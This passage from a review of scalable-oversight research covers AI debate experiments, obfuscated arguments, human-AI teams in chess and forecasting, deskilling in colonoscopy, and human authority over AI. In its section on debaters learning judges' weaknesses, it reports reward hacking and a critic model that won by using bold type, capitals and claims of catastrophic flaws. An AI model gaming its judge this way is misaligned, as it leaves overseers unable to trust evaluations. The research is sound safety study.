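Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), their human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% of the time without help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, at least when an opponent can quote the story.

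Much of the benefit may also come from hiding the story, because a debate then shows judges passages they would otherwise not see. Results were mixed when no text was hidden. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that weak AI judges with the same information as the debaters did not do significantly better after a debate than when they answered directly. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people did no better when they saw two opposing analyses. In Recchia and colleagues' study, however, arguments for both answers seemed to help where the AI was wrong.

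### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The judges could question the AIs, which had reference sources to cite.

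| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for mainstream judges, who gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was not significant.

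How debate compares with consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues' published counts imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If consultants had been right 70% of the time instead of about half, judges would have done as well with them as with a debate, assuming the judges' level of trust stayed the same. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. By the same calculation, those consultants would have needed to be right about 86% of the time to match debate.

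So these studies suggest that debate protects people from an AI that often argues for wrong answers better than advice does, but they don't establish that debate is better than advice from an AI that is usually right. The first case matters more for oversight, because an evaluator who can't check an AI's work doesn't know how often it is right.

### Judges who start with a wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study with human judges. It collected 507 judgements in five experiments, on ten science and technology topics such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the judges, but they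 were not experts and were not allowed to look anything up.

The main comparison involved 172 of these judges. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
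| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Debate judges were much more likely to abandon a wrong answer (35%) than a right one (11%). Consultancy judges abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate, yet their confidence rose more than debate judges' did.

Judges did worse than a coin toss before the debate because about half of them held a wrong belief about the general topic. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, is unlikely to accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Carro and colleagues kept the groups with and without a wrong belief roughly equal in size, dropping responses at random from a group that was too large.

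This makes the 16-point rise look more impressive than it is. A judge who is right 20% of the time and then starts guessing will improve by 30 points without learning which answer is true. Accuracy among the 45 judges with a wrong general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy among the other 47 rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Guessing can't explain that increase, but it was too small to be significant on its own.

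The final 57.6% is also weak evidence that judges could tell which side was right, since 92 random guesses would score at least that high about one time in eleven. Adding two other groups from the study, who answered after reading a debate but before discussing it, gives stronger evidence. Across the three groups, 324 judges were right 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after. The 59% is too far above 50% to be luck, but it is still a poor score for an evaluator.

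One likely reason is that these debates never narrowed to something the judge could check, like the single invoice. When one AI said that a supersonic airliner had flown passengers and the other denied it, a judge who couldn't look it up had to decide which AI sounded more believable. The study therefore tested whether people can recognise the truth in an argument without the final check that makes debate powerful in theory.

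### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might correct some individual errors. Carro and colleagues tested this afterwards by sorting 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the vote was right in 45.8% of groups before and 65.3% after. The two methods differed by only two groups after the debate, so the study can't show that weighting by confidence is better.

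Simple arithmetic explains most of the benefit of voting. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

For judges who are right 59% of the time, this gives 63%, close to what the study found. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. Judges who are right 44% of the time would fall to 41%. In the study, groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief were right after the debate only 41.7% of the time with a majority vote, and 44.4% with weighting.

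Larger juries would strengthen both effects, so choosing jurors well matters more than adding more of them. Discussion does not replace careful selection. In another of the experiments, 127 judges talked in small groups after the debate. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

### Arguments too tangled to check

In the invoice example, the honest AI always knew which half of the total was wrong. On harder questions, it may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Suppose its opponent presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. If the honest AI can only challenge a step at random, it will pick a sound one 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will conclude that the argument holds.

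Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a different game to address the problem. One AI, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, so it can express doubt without having to find the flaw.

They have a mathematical argument that honest play is a good strategy in this game, but an AI still has to learn to play that way. In the experiments in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the AI agents instead learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that gave the judge no useful information.

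A correct argument can also be too hard for the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters would narrow the dispute to one small inference, which the judge might check without understanding its terms. The researchers left open whether people can judge such steps reliably. Some disputes also don't reduce to one step, as when a diagnosis depends on weighing many weak signs together.

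### Do the debaters have to know more than the judge?

Debate has succeeded when the judge couldn't see the story being debated, so it may help only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with AI judges instead of people. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

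The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues suggest that these differences explain when a critic helps, but they call this a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Replies after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

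Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues that it also matters how much the debaters' knowledge differs from each other's. In Young's model,

gain from debate = √(K² + η²) − K

where K is the score that the better debater could reach alone and η is the value of what only the other one knows. If both know the same things, η is 0 and debate adds nothing. If K is 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds less than 0.01, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2.

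This need not conflict with the human studies, in which two copies of the same model helped people judge. Young's model compares debate with getting the best answer out of one AI, and has no human judge who needs convincing. Two identical debaters can still tell a person things that the person doesn't know. The need for a knowledge gap between debaters is therefore a weak objection to using debate on AI that knows far more than its judges, and a stronger one where the judge is already as capable as the debaters.

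### Debaters that learn the judge's weaknesses

An AI trained to win debates may learn to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of telling the truth. The evidence on this also comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model, and this copy received more reward the less the judge approved of the solution.

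Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points because, without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

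The critic exploited the judge too. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic used bold type and capital letters, and claimed that solutions had catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every debate and the model's accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a short critique may leave out detail a judge needs to understand a subtle mistake.

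Kenton and colleagues used a model as the judge because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging each exchange. So it matters how well AI judges perform, and Carro and colleagues found mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

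People might resist capital letters better than the AI judge did, but a debater trained to persuade people would learn different tricks. Carro's and Rahman's judges faced ordinary chatbots that were told to argue a side but not trained to win their votes. Khan and colleagues came closer to such training by having their AI debaters write up to 16 versions of an argument and use the most persuasive one, and their human judges still did well. But choosing among 16 drafts is a much weaker way to exploit a judge's weaknesses than a long training run.

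## Will people still add accuracy as AI improves?

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but teams of people and engines (chess programs) were still outscoring engines alone in 2014. By 2025, nearly all games between such teams ended in draws.

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won that year's tournament. In the final they beat a grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong human partner, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Hydra, a powerful chess machine, did not reach the quarter-finals. This suggests that skill at using engines can matter more than skill at chess, but a four-game final is a tiny sample. A team that relied on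 Hydra won the second tournament the next year, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006).

Results from larger sets of games are more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to rate 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves Stockfish rated best. But their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines' mistakes.

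The best direct comparison comes from a 2014 chess tournament between teams and unaided engines. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of 29 rounds. The teams led 53.5 to 42.5 over 96 games, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. They had played White, which moves first, slightly more often, but this explains only about one percentage point of their 56% score. Two equally strong sides would split wins and losses at least this unevenly about one time in ten. Against the most successful engine, a private one running on powerful hardware, the teams only tied, with four wins each and 22 draws.

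Players' own chess skill mattered much less when they teamed up with chess engines. Krakowski and colleagues (2023) followed 112 players through ordinary, human-engine team and engine-only tournaments. In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In team chess, a player's rating had no clear link with winning and only a weak one with avoiding defeat. The share of draws rose from 39% in ordinary chess to 54% in team chess and 77% in engine-only chess.

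In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards became world champion in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes beating earlier opponents with opening moves whose value engines could not yet calculate. Newer engines based on neural networks have made such wins very rare. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), the next final, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins, all of which resulted from the death of one player.

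Those draws show that neither team can beat the other, but they don't show that people add nothing. Nobody entered an engine alone for comparison, and a team slightly better than its engine might still draw every game. Chess also gives people fewer opportunities to add accuracy than most expert work does, because the engine has complete information about the position. A doctor, for example, may know something about a patient that the AI was never given.

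### Forecasting

In forecasting, the change came much faster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

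The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots, shows the same trend. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. AI systems then took the top two places that September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). On a different set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record.

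These contests set people against bots, so they don't show whether a mixed team would do better than either. Even a tie leaves room for a gain. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If a person and an AI both score B, the average of their forecasts scores

B × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

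where ρ measures how closely their errors match, and is 1 if they always make the same error. With ρ = 0.9, averaging lowers the score by 5%. With ρ = 0.6, it lowers it by 20%.

A weaker forecaster can also improve a stronger one's accuracy if their errors are different enough. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, where lower is better. A simple average of the two would have beaten the superforecasters only if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.78. The same limit would apply to people if an AI led them by that margin. Giving the weaker forecaster less weight would loosen the limit.

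The value of human forecasts now depends on how people's errors relate to the AI's. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found that current models' errors don't naturally differ from people's in the way a team needs. Metaculus could test this on its own data, because professionals and bots forecast 99 of the same questions in spring 2026. Researchers could use earlier questions to set the weights for combining human and bot forecasts, then check whether the combined forecast beats the bots on later ones.

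### Choosing experiments

People seem more likely to contribute in research, because it takes judgement as well as calculation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that judgement, the ability to choose experiments and learn from the results.

The study used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. In each attempt, a person or an AI decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt served as the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that an AI reached in 20, the AI was twice as efficient.

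Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only about every 15 months.

The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study has no team score, but it does suggest where a team might gain. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated experiments to check this. A person could let the AI propose experiments and insist on repeating any surprising result. But a developer could probably add the same rule to the AI's instructions, and the person's advantage would then soon disappear.

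The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. The drop wasn't statistically significant. No experts tried this version, so people might have struggled just as much.

TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, so it didn't test who is better at choosing one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. This is a real gap, but the answer key consists of researchers' preferences, so a model would lose points for correctly rejecting a mistaken preference that researchers share. Better evidence would come from funding proposals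 that people and AI disagree about and seeing which succeed.

### Losing the skill to check

People may also add less because using AI weakens their own skills. To catch a growth that an AI has missed, a doctor has to search the image as carefully as if the AI weren't there. If the AI usually finds the growths first, the doctor gets less practice at searching.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study, which covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three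 months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a different mix of patients, or some other change over those months, could have caused the drop. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI switched on, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Since AI raised detection in many trials, the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, although a severe loss of skill could produce the same figures.

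A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
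|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers removed it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, but the trial can't rule out a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and it isn't adjusted for differences between the patients in the two periods. The trial also had no group that never used AI, so ordinary learning over time could have hidden some decline.

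The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved around less when the AI was on. Doctors who get used to letting the AI direct their gaze could carry that habit into their next unaided examination and lose it later. The Polish situation is more relevant to human-AI teams, because people who check an AI's work every day never get a long break from it.

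A hospital may not notice this loss of skill while its doctors work with AI. Suppose the AI finds 900 of 1,000 growths and a doctor finds half of the 100 it misses, so the team finds 950. If the doctor's skill falls by a fifth, about the same relative drop as in Poland, the team finds 940. Hardly anyone would notice the team's detection rate falling by one percentage point. Hospitals could measure the loss, and perhaps prevent it, by having doctors do some examinations without AI.

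### Can people keep a useful role?

The founders of Sampura Research think people will have strengths that AI lacks for many years, even though they expect AI to match or exceed people on most tasks. They argue that people make different mistakes from AI, know what people value, and are independent of the systems they judge. The founders left Google DeepMind in 2026 to start the nonprofit, with an initial $11 million from Coefficient Giving. Their first aim is to build better judges, meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI's behaviour is correct and aligned.

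In principle, people can add accuracy because they make different mistakes from AI, but the possible gain shrinks as AI improves. A perfect partner could add at most 10 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 1 point to that of an AI that is right 99% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' nine-source study, the complementarity region was already only 8.9% of items. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because a way of combining people and AI that works now may stop working as either changes.

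Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones, since the early sandwiching results may have depended on people knowing things the AI didn't. AI judges already do better than people on some tests. In Carro and colleagues' debate study, GPT-5.2 judged far more accurately than people did, though the people weren't allowed to look anything up.

Experts also cost more than AI. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so a company could buy about 32 AI attempts for the price of one expert attempt. Even if an expert would improve accuracy, the company might gain more by spending the money on further AI attempts or a second AI. The benefit of a second AI depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first, as people often do.

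Independence is the strongest reason to keep people checking, because it can matter even when they are much less accurate than an AI judge. Suppose 2% of an AI's outputs contain a particular kind of harmful mistake, and an AI judge trained on similar data approves every one of them. A person who recognises the mistake only half the time and checks 300 randomly chosen outputs has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Developers could then look for the cause and correct it everywhere. The person might still be less accurate than the AI judge across the 300 outputs, so a simple accuracy score would miss this benefit.

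People can add accuracy this way only if they judge independently in practice. If they see the AI judge's verdict first, they may accept it. They also need enough skill to recognise mistakes, and developers need time to sort real mistakes from false alarms. Another company's AI might provide some of the same independence more cheaply, unless both companies' systems miss the same mistakes.

### Accuracy and authority

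Experiments can test whether people make a team more accurate, one task at a time, and the answer may change with the next model. Whether people should have the final say is a separate question, which depends partly on who has the right to decide and who is accountable for the result.

An AI may be far better than a cancer patient at predicting how long a treatment would extend the patient's life, and its forecast should inform the patient's choice. But the patient still has the right to decide whether the extra months are worth the side effects. AI also needs to learn from people what they value, and people often disagree. For example, reasonable people differ over when someone has become too dependent on an AI companion. Adding more human judges would reveal that disagreement without settling it.

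Some human authority doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any company had given agents control of its research priorities or spending. This shows that people still made these decisions, but not that they made them better than an AI would.

People who keep authority over an AI can reduce accuracy if they overrule it on questions that it answers better than they do. But they can stay in charge without reviewing every answer. A hospital could let an AI read routine scans while its doctors decide which mistakes matter most, audit a random sample of the readings and keep the power to switch the AI off. The doctors would still need enough skill and independent information to know when to use that power.
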